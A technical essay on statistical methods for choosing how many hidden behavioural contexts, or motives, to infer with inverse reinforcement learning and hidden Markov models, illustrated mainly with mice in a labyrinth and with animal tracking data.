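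Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, doubt that this condition often holds for animals. A hidden Markov model has hidden states that follow a Markov chain, and each state has its own distribution of observations. HIQL is a model of this kind in which the states are contexts and each context's distribution comes from a reward. Pohle and colleagues add that, even when the model is correct, statisticians have not fully established that BIC finds the right number of hidden states.

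Zhu and colleagues used BIC to compare models with one to four contexts in the labyrinth. BIC was lowest with two contexts, for both the thirsty mice and the others. That result depends heavily on dataset size. Suppose each extra context adds 508 parameters, one reward for each of four actions at 127 nodes. With about 4,000 decisions, as in the selected trips they used, an extra context must raise the average training score by 0.53 per decision to improve BIC. With 95,200 steps, the required rise is only 0.03. A fourth or fifth context could therefore raise the score per decision equally in both datasets but improve BIC only in the larger one.

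### BIC on the PRISM scores

The published training scores allow a rough BIC calculation for PRISM. Each fit used four fifths of the labyrinth data, or about 95,200 steps. Going from five contexts to six raises the average training score from −0.5373 to −0.5122, a total gain of about 2,390 nats over those steps.

At 508 parameters per context, the penalty is 508 × 5.73, or about 2,912 nats, so BIC rejects the sixth context. But 508 is arguably too many, because behaviour depends on the rewards only through the action probabilities. The four probabilities at each node must add up to 1, so only three are free, which gives 381 parameters per context. With 381 parameters, the penalty falls to about 2,184 nats and BIC accepts the sixth context.

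The count of free numbers could be lower still, because in a record of moves between nodes, a mouse has a choice only at the 63 junctions. Each junction has three options and so two free numbers, which gives 126 in total and a penalty of about 722.

These figures leave out the switching network. PRISM's network has about 50,000 parameters, but most are present whatever $K$ is, and each further context adds only 129. Adding those 129 to the 381 raises the penalty to about 2,923, and the sixth context fails again. The calculation also treats the averages over folds as a single fit and assumes that each fit reached the maximum likelihood, although Sheng and colleagues penalised rapid switching. It also assumes that the scores are log probabilities of the actions, which they would not be if there was leakage.

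The difference between the training and test scores gives limited evidence about which parameter count is closest. By the reasoning behind AIC, the training score should exceed the test score by about $p/n$ per step. At six contexts the difference is 0.009, which corresponds to about 870 parameters in total, or 145 per context. Other values of $K$ give about 135 to 280 per context. This suggests that the model is less flexible than its nominal size implies, and that the sixth context would pass. However, the training and test segments probably come from the same mice, and the difference might be larger with new ones.

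BIC does not support three contexts under any of these parameter counts. The fourth context raises the training log-likelihood by about 5,344 nats and the fifth by about 4,203. Both gains exceed the largest penalty, 3,651 nats, which counts 508 rewards and 129 network parameters.

### Extra contexts absorb what the model leaves out

Higher numbers of contexts deserve distrust because extra contexts can improve a model's score even when the animal has no goals. For example, an animal on a circular track might simply keep moving in the same direction, turning round on one step in ten. Suppose the modeller's states include its position but not its direction. At every position the animal goes each way half the time, so a model with one context scores −0.693. A model with two contexts, one favouring clockwise moves and the other anticlockwise, can score −0.325.

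Over 1,000 steps, that is a gain of 368 nats. If the track has ten positions, the second context adds 20 rewards, which BIC penalises by only about 69 nats. Cross-validation on new animals would also favour two contexts, even without leakage. The second context only stands in for a missing variable, the last direction of travel, although the fitted rewards would look like two desires. One context would be enough if the model's states included that direction.

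Pohle and colleagues tested how often this kind of misspecification leads to the wrong number of states. They simulated an animal with two hidden states, one with short steps and one with long steps. In each of seven scenarios, they changed one detail that the fitted models ignored. For each scenario they generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations and fitted models with two to five states, using 150 random starting points each time. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each criterion correctly picked two states.

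| What the fitted models ignored | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Large errors in 0.5% of observations | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| An unusually long tail in one state's step lengths | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Bouts whose lengths do not fit a Markov chain | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
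| Correlated step lengths within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

BIC was reliable when the model was right and poor under most of the changes. Several of these changes have counterparts in the labyrinth, where ten mice share one set of rewards and their thirst changes over the night. Bout lengths are a problem for HIQL in particular, because a Markov chain makes one step the most likely length of a bout. A direct run from the entrance to the water passes six forks, so the "water" context should almost never last only one step there. In the simulations, ignoring bout lengths was enough to make BIC pick three states instead of two in all 100 datasets.

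The last column is the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which replaces $\log L$ in BIC with the joint log probability of the observations and the most likely state sequence. It therefore favours states that are easy to tell apart, which worked well here because short and long steps differ clearly. When Pohle and colleagues simulated three states with overlapping distributions, ICL selected only two in more than 60% of datasets, while BIC was almost always right. In a maze, a mouse heading home and a mouse exploring may make the same turn at many junctions, so ICL could easily select a model that merges two real contexts.

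The problem is at least as bad in real records. Pohle and colleagues fitted models to 25,103 hourly positions of one muskox in Greenland, for which biologists expected three or four kinds of behaviour. AIC and BIC were still improving at nine states, the largest number tested. In two states of the five-state model, the muskox moved an average of 3.4 and 10.8 metres per hour, and the GPS collar had an error of about 10 metres. The model may have split resting into two states according to how noisy the collar's readings were.

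Leaving a daily rhythm out of a model can inflate the number of states it appears to need. An early analysis of GPS tracks from Florida panthers assumed that the probabilities of switching between states were constant. BIC favoured as many as six states, although the researchers mostly worked with three that they could interpret. A reanalysis of the four animals with the longest records let the switching probabilities vary with the time of day, and the best number of states fell from six or more to four or five. In simulated tracks with two states and a daily rhythm, models that ignored the rhythm recovered the correct number of states in fewer than half of 100 datasets, while models that included it did so in all 100. For the real panthers, even the better model favoured more states than researchers could interpret, presumably because it still omitted influences such as habitat and roads.

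Collecting more data makes this worse. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem by Cai, Campbell and Broderick about finite mixtures, which have hidden groups but no order in time. If the model assumes the wrong shape for the groups, the number of groups it infers grows with the sample. This happens because, when no finite number of groups reproduces the data exactly, each additional group usually brings the model a little closer. The resulting gain in $\log L$ grows in proportion to $n$, while BIC's penalty grows only with $\log n$, so with enough data the gain from even a small improvement exceeds the penalty.

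The theorem does not strictly cover models with switching, but simulations by Dupont and colleagues are consistent with it. In two of their scenarios, a version of BIC that did well with 5,000 observations chose the correct $K$ only about half as often with 12,000. A large $K$ inferred from a long record may therefore be due more to the length of the record than to the animal.

### Letting the model set the number

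Some methods infer $K$ along with the rewards. The most common approach uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows for an unlimited number of contexts but expects most of the data to fall into a few. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of it called the Chinese restaurant process, after diners who tend to join crowded tables. The method goes through the trajectories one at a time. If there are $M$ trajectories and $M_k$ of the others currently belong to context $k$, the prior probabilities for the next assignment are

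$$P(\text{context } k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new context}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the method is assigning one of 100 trajectories to a context. Of the other 99, 60 belong to "water" and 39 to "home", so the prior probabilities are 0.60 for "water", 0.39 for "home" and 0.01 for a new context. The method multiplies each of these by the probability of the trajectory under the corresponding reward. If a trial reward for the new context makes the trajectory 200 times as probable as the water reward does, and the home reward gives it a negligible probability, the new context has a probability of about 0.77. The method removes any context that loses all its trajectories.

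Choi and Kim introduced a method of this type in 2012 for rewards that are weighted sums of known state features. Bighashdel and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with neural networks. In a simulated grid world with between one and six true rewards, they compared their adaptive method with versions that fixed the number at two or five. Fixing the number too high or too low led to policies that lost more of the demonstrators' true reward, and the adaptive method's performance depended less on the true number.

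But the modeller still has to choose $\alpha$, the concentration parameter. When Bighashdel and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the method inferred more contexts. With three true rewards, the policies were best when $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 1. The prior also favours some values of $K$ over others. Before any behaviour is observed, the expected number of contexts for 238 trajectories is about six at $\alpha = 1$ and between one and two at $\alpha = 0.1$. This number rises slowly with more trajectories.

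Both of these methods assign whole trajectories to contexts. Other researchers have used the Dirichlet process to divide a trajectory into segments, where it tends to create redundant contexts. Zhu and colleagues explain that the basic version does not model how contexts persist. If two contexts have nearly the same reward, the predictions hardly depend on which one is active, and the prior puts no extra penalty on switching between them. A single bout of water-seeking can then appear as rapid switching between two copies of the "water" context.

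Surana and Srivastava addressed this in 2014 with a "sticky" prior, which gives extra probability to staying in the present context. Each jump between copies lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so a single context is usually more probable than several copies. Zhu and colleagues object that the calculations are slow even for problems of moderate size. A sticky prior also doesn't correct for misspecification. The animal on the circular track keeps its direction for ten steps on average, so switches between its two spurious contexts would be rare enough to remain probable under a sticky prior.

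Dupont and colleagues take a different route, which starts with too many states and removes the unnecessary ones during fitting. They maximise

$$\log L + C\sum_{j} \log \pi_j - \sum_{j} p_\lambda(\mu_{j+1}-\mu_j),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the share of time spent in state $j$ and the $\mu_j$ are the states' average observations in increasing order. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so the middle term discourages states that the animal hardly ever uses. The penalty $p_\lambda$ rises with the gap between neighbouring averages while the gap is small, and then stays constant. It therefore pulls similar states together until they merge and leaves distinct ones alone. The estimate of $K$ is the number of different averages that remain.

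They tested this on simulated animals with three states, using six scenarios, mostly adapted from Pohle and colleagues, at two sample sizes. The version that allows switching to depend on outside variables found three states in more than 85% of datasets in ten of the twelve settings. When there were outliers, it always found three, while AIC and BIC always overestimated. But the models could have at most four states, so they could overcount by at most one.

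The method also did poorly when individuals moved at different speeds within the same state, because it treated some of those differences as separate states. On the tracks of eight narwhals, it found two states, slow searching and fast directed travel, while BIC chose five and AIC chose eight, the maximum allowed. Two states are easier to interpret than five or eight, but nobody knows the true number for narwhals.

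Applied to rewards, a penalty on distance might keep duplicates that it should merge, because potential shaping can change a reward without changing the optimal policy. The penalty should instead be on the distance between policies, with most weight on the states that the animal visits.

### Rules for stopping

A common rule for choosing $K$ is to take the smallest value whose held-out score is within one standard error of the best score. This avoids adding contexts for small gains that could be noise. The PRISM averages were published without standard errors, but a modeller using the rule would choose three contexts over six only if the standard error were at least 0.125, which is more than the whole gain from adding the second context. An error of 0.024 would be enough to choose five over six.

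The rule for choosing the number of contexts uses the standard error, which depends on the data as much as on the animal. Treating related segments as independent makes the standard error too small, which leads to more contexts, while a study with few mice has a large standard error and ends up with fewer. Comparing scores from held-out mice, mouse by mouse, would make the rule more trustworthy, but the rule still cannot remove a context that improves prediction by standing in for a variable missing from the model.

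Another rule discards any context that is active for less than a set share of the time. This removes contexts that explain only a handful of odd steps, like the outliers in the simulations, but also motives that are real but rare. Rosenberg and colleagues found that drinking and leaving together took up only 16% of the thirsty mice's time in the maze. At least one of them therefore took up 8% or less, and a 10% threshold would remove it even though anyone watching the mice can see it. Pohle and colleagues faced a similar choice with their four-state muskox model, in which a long-distance travelling state was active about 6% of the time. The state could have represented flight from predators, but they judged this unlikely in that part of Greenland. They based their decision on knowledge of the place, which a fixed threshold can't replace.

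A more principled test uses simulation. The modeller fits a model with $K$ contexts, uses it to generate perhaps 100 artificial datasets of the same size as the real one, and fits models with $K$ and $K+1$ contexts to each. Since the artificial data have exactly $K$ contexts, any improvement in fit from adding another is due to overfitting. If the improvement on the real data is larger than on 95 of the 100 artificial datasets, $K$ contexts do not fully explain the real data.

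The main burden is computing time. Sheng and colleagues report that one labyrinth fit with three contexts takes about five minutes. At that rate, 200 fits would take about 17 hours, or about a week if each fit were run from ten starting points.

A failed test also does not mean that the animal has another context, since the real data might differ from the simulations because of time of day, memory or differences between mice. A long record will probably fail the test at every $K$. The simulations are more useful if the modeller also checks where they differ from the real behaviour. In the panther study, the models with constant switching probabilities produced the same average movement at every hour, while the real animals had a clear daily cycle. This difference pointed to the missing variable, time of day, and adding it improved the models more than adding states did.

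A shuffled-context test checks whether the inferred contexts match the behaviour better than arbitrary ones. The modeller cuts the inferred sequence of contexts into bouts, puts the bouts in random order, refits one reward to each shuffled context and compares the scores. Shuffling keeps the number of contexts and the lengths of the bouts, so these alone can't explain a better score for the original order.

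However, the original order has an unfair advantage because the fitting procedure chose it to suit these actions. It would do better than the shuffled versions even if the animal moved at random. To correct for this, the modeller should repeat the whole procedure, including the shuffling, on data simulated from a model with one reward, and check that the advantage is larger in the real data. This tests whether there is more than one context, but not how many there are. To test a particular split, say between "home" and "explore", the modeller can shuffle only the steps in those two contexts and simulate the data from a model that merges them. Labels that come from outside the fit, such as whether a mouse is thirsty, don't have this problem, so shuffling them among the animals gives a fair comparison.

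### Choosing by interpretability

Researchers often choose the number that gives contexts they can name. Zhu and colleagues chose three contexts this way for the mice that chose between two water spouts, where BIC supported either two or three. In "exploitation", the mouse stays with a spout that has just given water and leaves one that has not, which is the best strategy in this task. In "disengaged", it usually stays after a success but chooses at random after an error. In "exploration", it tends to switch spouts whatever the last outcome. The mice chose correctly on 86%, 64% and 56% of trials in these contexts, respectively.

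Zhu and colleagues argue that setting $K$ by hand lets researchers choose how finely to divide behaviour to suit their question. The third context did lead to a finding that was not built into the method. Just after the water moved to the other spout, the mouse was more likely to explore if it had been exploiting just before, which suggests a deliberate response by an animal that knew the task. The third context typically lasted only a few trials, so a rule against short segments, like the one Sheng and colleagues applied to the robot, might have removed it.

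Pohle and colleagues also defend judgement, but within a fixed procedure. They advise modellers to decide which numbers of states are plausible before fitting, inspect what each added state does, check the fit for signs of missing structure, and use criteria such as BIC only as a guide. If several numbers remain plausible, modellers should report results for all of them. Pohle and colleagues accept that the final choice is partly subjective, but argue that a transparent judgement is at least as scientific as a supposedly objective rule that gives poor answers. This argument is convincing for a researcher who wants a useful summary of behaviour.

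Sheng and colleagues chose three contexts partly because they expected water-seeking, homing and exploration, so their report that the three contexts matched known biological drives is less convincing as evidence that the contexts are real. Some of that agreement came from the choice of $K$. They also chose three partly to match SWIRL, so the shared number of contexts doesn't independently confirm it. It is also easy to find a plausible name for a context. One that leads into one half of the maze could be called "exploring", "patrolling" or "searching for another exit", and the fit would not rule out any of these.

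Researchers could make interpretability a stricter test by writing down in advance where each context should lead and when it should become active. They could also ask people who do not know the hypothesis to name the fitted policies, with some policies from shuffled contexts mixed in. If the judges name the shuffled ones just as readily, the names are weak evidence that the fitted contexts are real.

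A claim about one motive may not depend on the total number of contexts. If a context that leads to the water port appears at every $K$ from two to six, with much the same policy and at much the same times, the evidence for it does not depend on whether "explore" is one context or three. If it appears at $K = 3$ but breaks up at $K = 4$, the choice of $K$ has produced part of the result. Refitting on resampled trips can extend this check by showing which contexts recur when both the trips and $K$ vary.

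## How much data each context needs

A dataset can be too small to reveal all the contexts a demonstrator has. Each context needs enough data for the model to estimate its reward, and it must last long enough, or differ enough from the others, for the model to distinguish it. More detailed rewards need more data.

### A small share of the data

If a context is active in a share $p$ of $n$ trajectories, the model learns that context's reward from about $pn$ trajectories. A context active in 5% of 200 trajectories therefore has ten. If the modeller holds out a fifth of the data, about eight of the ten remain for fitting and two for testing.

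Two test trajectories provide very little information. A 95% confidence interval from two values extends almost 13 standard errors either side of their average, compared with about two in a large sample. A random split also has a 10% chance of putting none of the ten trajectories in the test set. Cross-validation tests on all ten in turn, but it doesn't add any data.

When contexts change within a trajectory, it is better to measure data in steps than in trajectories. The selected labyrinth trips contain about 4,000 decisions, so a context that covers 5% of them has 200, or fewer than two for each of the 127 nodes. The larger dataset has about 95,200 training steps, so a context with the same share has about 37 per node. Mice spread their visits unevenly, so many nodes have far fewer.

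Reward estimates are noisy when they come from few observations. The mouse turns left 73% of the time because left is worth 1 more than right. The standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.23 after 100 visits to the junction and 0.71 after ten. After five visits, there is a 21% chance that the mouse has turned left every time. The logarithm of the ratio of left to right turns is then infinite, and a solver that works from action frequencies, as HIQL's does, cannot give an answer without some correction.

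Suboptimality falls faster with sample size than the error in the reward estimate does. The standard error of a reward falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but for noisy demonstrators like these, the suboptimality caused by a small reward error is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as $1/n$. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a rate of this kind for new environments, with a constant that grows with the number of independent quantities in the reward. Where suboptimality falls as $1/n$, splitting the data evenly over $K$ contexts multiplies each context's suboptimality by $K$. A context with 5% of the data has 20 times the suboptimality it would have with all of it.

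These figures assume that each step's context is known, but the model usually has to infer it from the same data.

### Telling contexts apart

Each action is evidence about the active context if the contexts give it different probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how quickly this evidence accumulates:

$$D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) = \sum_a \pi_1(a) \log \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

The divergence between the two contexts' choice probabilities is the average gain per step in the log odds for context 1 when context 1 is active. Suppose the mouse turns left 70% of the time in context 1 and 50% in context 2. The divergence is then 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 nats. Odds of 20 to 1 require log 20, or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 36 steps on average. After 36 steps, the evidence still favours the wrong context about 9% of the time, because the mouse sometimes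 turns right more often than usual.

In a maze the divergence varies from place to place, so it should be averaged, weighted by how often the mouse visits each place. If the two policies differ at only a quarter of the steps, the number of steps needed rises from 36 to about 146. Policies that strongly favour one option are much easier to detect. At a junction with three options, the divergence between a mouse that takes the route to the water 90% of the time and one that chooses at random is about 0.70 nats. Four or five such junctions are enough for 20-to-1 odds, and a direct run to the port passes six. A short "water" bout can therefore be easy to identify even when a much longer "home" bout is hard to distinguish from "explore".

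Contexts that switch faster than evidence accumulates cannot be separated reliably. If the 70% and 50% contexts each last ten steps on average, a typical bout provides 0.82 nats of evidence, or odds of only 2.3 to 1. The switching rule makes short bouts even harder to detect. If the probability of staying in a context is 0.9 at each step, adding a bout to the inferred sequence replaces two "stay" probabilities of 0.9 with two "switch" probabilities of 0.1. This lowers the sequence's log probability by 2 log 9, or 4.4 nats, which takes about 53 steps of evidence to offset. The most probable sequence will therefore leave out most of the real ten-step bouts.

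More trajectories improve the estimates of the two policies but do not solve this problem, because a ten-step bout still contains only ten actions. A better switching rule can help, for example if the mouse nearly always changes context at the water port, but the rule then largely determines where the boundary between contexts falls, rather than the choices around it.

### What theory says about mixtures

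Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which each trajectory comes from one of $K$ Markov chains and never switches. *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that doubling the length of the trajectories squares the misclassification rate, so an error rate of 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 100. This happens because the total divergence grows in proportion to length.

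In *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022) prove that their algorithm can label every trajectory correctly, with high probability, given roughly $K^2S$ trajectories of length $K^{3/2}t_{\text{mix}}$. $K$ is the number of contexts, $S$ is the number of states, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, roughly how many steps it takes before the chain's state barely depends on where it started. Going from two contexts to six multiplies the number of trajectories needed for this guarantee by 9 and their length by about 5.

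The omitted constants also affect how many trajectories are needed. The number grows with the inverse square of the rarest context's share, so a 5% context needs 100 times as many as a 50% one. It also grows with the inverse eighth power of the difference between the chains, so halving that difference multiplies the number by 256. Kausik and colleagues describe these constants as conservative.

Their experiment used 1,000 trajectories from two versions of an eight-by-eight grid, with a mixing time of about 25 steps. The clustering error dropped sharply once the trajectories reached 60 to 70 steps. The full method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly on average, against 73.2% for expectation-maximisation from random starting points. Both methods had the same data, so a failure to recover contexts can result from a bad starting point as well as from too little data.

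However, both versions of the grid used the same policy and differed only in their dynamics. Situational rewards change the policy and leave the dynamics the same, which does not satisfy the theorem's separation condition for decision processes. In a maze where each turn leads to a fixed node, the modeller can get around this by ignoring the actions and treating the record as a chain of nodes, so that different policies give different chains.

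*Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) shows that no algorithm can label nearly every trajectory correctly unless the trajectory length times the divergence per step grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trajectories. Lee and colleagues also point out that the method of Kausik and colleagues relies on a frequently visited state where the chains clearly differ. If a chain visits all its states about equally, that method's guarantee requires trajectory lengths that grow with $S^3$, where $S$ is the number of states. Lee and colleagues' algorithm reduces this to about $S^2$. For 127 nodes, that is 16,129 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with 500 in a labyrinth segment. Shorter segments may work in practice, but the guarantee does not cover them.

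*Markovletics* (2024), which extends this work to continuous time, notes that just counting visits to each state is enough to sort long trajectories if the chains spend their time in different places. For mice, time spent near the water port could distinguish the trajectories.

For contexts that switch within a trajectory, the closest result is by Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*. They consider two hidden states, each with its own distribution over a finite set of observations. The number of observations needed to learn those distributions to a given accuracy grows, in the worst case, as

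$$\frac{1}{\delta^2\,\epsilon^4\,\zeta^4}$$

where $\delta$ is the smaller of the two switching probabilities, $\zeta$ is the distance between the distributions, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the present state reveals about the next one. If each state persists with probability 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.8. If each persists with probability 0.6, $\delta$ is 0.4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The smaller $\epsilon$ multiplies the data needed by 256 and the larger $\delta$ divides it by 16, so by this scaling the model needs 16 times as much. If each persists with probability 0.5, the hidden state is a fresh coin toss at every step, and no amount of data is enough, because many different pairs of distributions then give the same record.

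This result does not apply exactly to IRL, where the probabilities also depend on the demonstrator's location, but it shows that a model can sometimes learn two policies well even when it cannot identify which one was active at a given step. With enough bouts, a study could support the claim that mice have two motives even if its coloured strips of inferred contexts are unreliable.

### How detailed each reward can be

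The two-spout experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how quickly one can run short of data when inferring a detailed reward. The mouse's state is a record of its last $L$ trials. Each trial has two possible choices and two possible outcomes, so there are $4^L$ states. The data are 64 sessions from nine mice, with about 87 trials per session, or about 5,570 trials in total. The table shows the average number of trials per state, assuming the trials are divided equally among mice and contexts.

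| History length $L$ | States | All mice, one context | One mouse, one of three contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,392 | 52 |
| 2 | 16 | 348 | 13 |
| 3 | 64 | 87 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 22 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Zhu and colleagues tried all five history lengths with a single context, pooling the data from all the mice. The held-out log-likelihood peaked at $L=3$ and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting. At the longest histories even the training score fell, apparently because many states had too few trials.

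They then kept $L=3$ for the models with three contexts, including the separate model of each mouse. But those models have only about three trials per state and context, fewer than the pooled model had at $L=5$, where it was already overfitting. Starting each mouse's model from the pooled fit makes the contexts comparable, but it does not stop the rewards from fitting noise. The best history length for one context can easily be too long for three, so the modeller should choose $L$ again after choosing $K$.

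The strategies that Zhu and colleagues describe are better supported than the individual rewards. The rate at which a mouse stays after a success or switches after an error is an average over many histories, so estimating it takes far fewer trials than estimating 64 states separately.

Counting all possible states can also make the data seem scarcer than they are. SWIRL's two-location history has 16,129 possible states in the labyrinth, but a mouse can only move between neighbouring nodes. The maze has 126 connections, each crossable in either direction, so only about 250 states ever occur. The training data provide about 380 steps for each of these, before the steps are divided among contexts.

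The robot recordings have a different weakness. Sheng and colleagues report that a trajectory covers only 0.37% of the 2,048 states, or about eight, and visits each of those about seven times. They consider the repeat visits enough to estimate the dynamics, but these are often successive frames of a slowly moving arm, which provide less information than visits on separate occasions. Each state also has 32 possible actions, and the model divides the visits among four contexts.

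### A shorter planning horizon

The discount factor also affects how easily a reward can overfit. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which $\gamma$ a modeller should use when the demonstrator's own discount factor is $\gamma_0$. With $N$ observed state-action pairs, they bound the suboptimality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

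$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that can be optimal at $\gamma$. The first term is the error from estimating the reward with limited data. It grows with $\gamma$, partly because a longer horizon allows more policies and so more ways to fit noise. The second term is the error from using a shorter horizon than the demonstrator's, and it disappears when $\gamma=\gamma_0$. An intermediate value of $\gamma$ is therefore usually best.

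The bound explains the direction of each effect but is too loose to use for choosing $\gamma$. For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions and $\gamma=\gamma_0=0.99$, $N$ must exceed two million before the bound drops below the largest possible loss.

Xu and colleagues therefore choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation. They put 80% of the observations in a training set, draw 20 values of $\gamma$ at random between 0 and $\gamma_0$, and fit a reward for each. They keep the value whose policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the fewest validation states. They tested this with two IRL algorithms on four kinds of simulated grid, with ten environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. The best $\gamma$ was below 0.99 in every task and for every amount of data. The values chosen by cross-validation were almost as good as those chosen using the demonstrator's action in every state, and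 better than the true discount factor.

As the amount of data increased, the best horizon started long, shortened, and then lengthened again. Xu and colleagues explain that with very little data, a long horizon helps the model work out what to do in states it has never seen, and that this benefit outweighs the overfitting. We would not expect the long starting horizon from the bound alone.

A rare context and a common one in the same record may therefore need different horizons, but published models generally use one $\gamma$ for all contexts. A shorter horizon reduces overfitting only if it restricts the policies a model can produce. The theorem's policy count is one at $\gamma=0$ only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. HIQL and PRISM can reproduce any policy at any $\gamma$, so a shorter horizon would not reduce their overfitting in the original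 maze. Shorter horizons are more promising for rewards that depend only on location.

A low chosen $\gamma$ is also not evidence that the animal is impatient. If a context ends with probability 0.1 at each step and the mouse ignores what comes afterwards, a true discount factor of 0.99 appears as 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

### Sharing data between contexts

A rare context needs less data of its own if data from the other contexts also help to infer its reward. One way to do this is to build all the rewards from the same features. In the method by Bighashdel and colleagues, a base network turns a description of each state into a set of features, and a smaller network for each context turns those features into a reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* similarly uses the same motifs throughout the record and changes only their weights. If five features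 are enough, a rare context in the labyrinth needs five weights instead of 127 or 508 rewards.

The drawback is that the common contexts largely determine the features. If mice usually care about the port and the exit, the features may describe only distance to those two places. A rare visit to a favourite resting corner would then look like a weak form of one of the usual motives, even if the behaviour was clear.

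A hierarchical prior is more flexible. It gives each context its own reward but assumes that all the rewards come from a common distribution, which the model also estimates. In a simple case, the estimate for a context with $m$ observations is

$$\frac{m}{m+c}\times\text{its own average} \;+\; \frac{c}{m+c}\times\text{the shared average}$$

The constant $c$ is large when single observations are noisy and small when the true rewards differ widely between contexts. With $c=10$, a context's own estimate gets 91% of the weight if it has 100 observations and 33% if it has five. This reduces noise where it is worst, but it also makes the rarest contexts look most like the average. A modeller who uses such a prior therefore can't cite the similarity of two rewards as a finding. The rewards also need a common convention for their potentials before they are averaged, because otherwise the model would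 average arbitrary numbers.

Pooling individuals gives every context more data, nine times as much in the two-spout experiment. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports pooling for a simple human movement. It infers the costs that people appear to minimise when they reach (a cost is a negative reward), and lets the weights on those costs vary during the movement. One set of weights for all people and postures appeared to be enough to reproduce the smooth, bell-shaped profile of human reaches. This is a fairly lenient test, because many different costs produce smooth reaches.

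Pooling data across mice can also create spurious contexts. If half the mice prefer left turns and half prefer right, a pooled model may use a separate context for each group. A modeller can check for this by seeing whether each mouse stays in one context nearly all the time. A modeller can also compare the pooled and individual models on held-out trials from each mouse. If the pooled model predicts better, individual differences are too small to estimate from the available data, though they may still exist.

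### Planning with simulated demonstrators

No formula combines all these effects for a real study, so the best way to find out what a dataset can support is to simulate it:

1. Build a demonstrator with known rewards and a known switching rule in the real maze. A model fitted to pilot data is a reasonable start, but the modeller should add harder versions with a 5% context, shorter bouts or more similar policies.
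2. Generate perhaps 100 datasets with the intended number of animals, trajectories and steps.
3. Run the whole analysis on each one, including the choice of $K$ by whichever selection criterion the study will use, without giving it the true answer.
4. Match the inferred contexts to the true ones in the order that gives the best agreement, since their numbering is arbitrary.
5. Report how often the analysis recovers $K$, the rewards and the boundaries.

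The report should give results for each context separately, because a model that never detects a context covering 5% of steps can still label 95% of steps correctly. For rewards, it is more useful to report how suboptimal the resulting policy is under each true reward than to compare reward maps, because potential shaping can make equivalent maps look different. For boundaries, the report should give the share of true switches that the model places within, say, five steps of their actual position, and the number of false switches. With 100 datasets, a recovery rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

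Published simulations only partly show how much data each context needs. Zhu and colleagues tested how well HIQL predicts with smaller subsets of their gridworld data, but they checked the inferred rewards and switching times only for the full 1,024 trajectories, five times as many as in their thirsty-mouse dataset. Sheng and colleagues also used 1,024. Both studies set $K$ to its correct value of two when comparing inferred and true rewards, so neither shows how often the full analysis would find the correct $K$.

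Refitting with the true context labels helps locate the cause of a failure. If the rewards are still poor, the context has too little data or its reward is too detailed, and the fit needs more trajectories, more sharing between contexts or a simpler reward. If the rewards improve to an acceptable level, the problem is that the model can't separate the contexts. Starting the fit from the true rewards then tests whether a better starting point would help. If it doesn't, the study needs longer bouts, or a maze with more junctions where the motives lead in different directions.

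The simulations should also include demonstrators without the context, to measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose the analysis finds a 5% context in 30 of 100 datasets that contain it and in 5 of 100 that do not. Finding it in the real data then favours its existence by 6 to 1, as long as the simulations resemble the animal. Failing to find it favours its absence by only 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1, so a study of that size could hardly rule the context out.

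## Refitting on resampled data

A context that exists only because of a few odd trips should disappear if the experiment is repeated. Running the labyrinth again with new mice is expensive, but the bootstrap approximates a repeat. The modeller draws new datasets from the old one, refits the model to each, and checks whether the same contexts come back.

### The procedure

1. Draw as many mice as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, and take all the trajectories of each chosen mouse. Some mice appear two or three times and others not at all.
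2. Repeat every part of the analysis that used the data, including the selection of trips and, if the data decided it, the choice of $K$.
3. Fit the model from about ten random starts and keep the fit with the best training score.
4. Match the new contexts to those of the original fit.
5. Compare each context with its match and record the result separately for each context.

About 100 resamples are enough to show roughly how much the fits vary. Resampling single steps breaks up the sequences that the switching rule depends on. Resampling trajectories keeps them intact but treats 24 segments from one mouse as if they came from 24 mice, so the fits vary less than they should.

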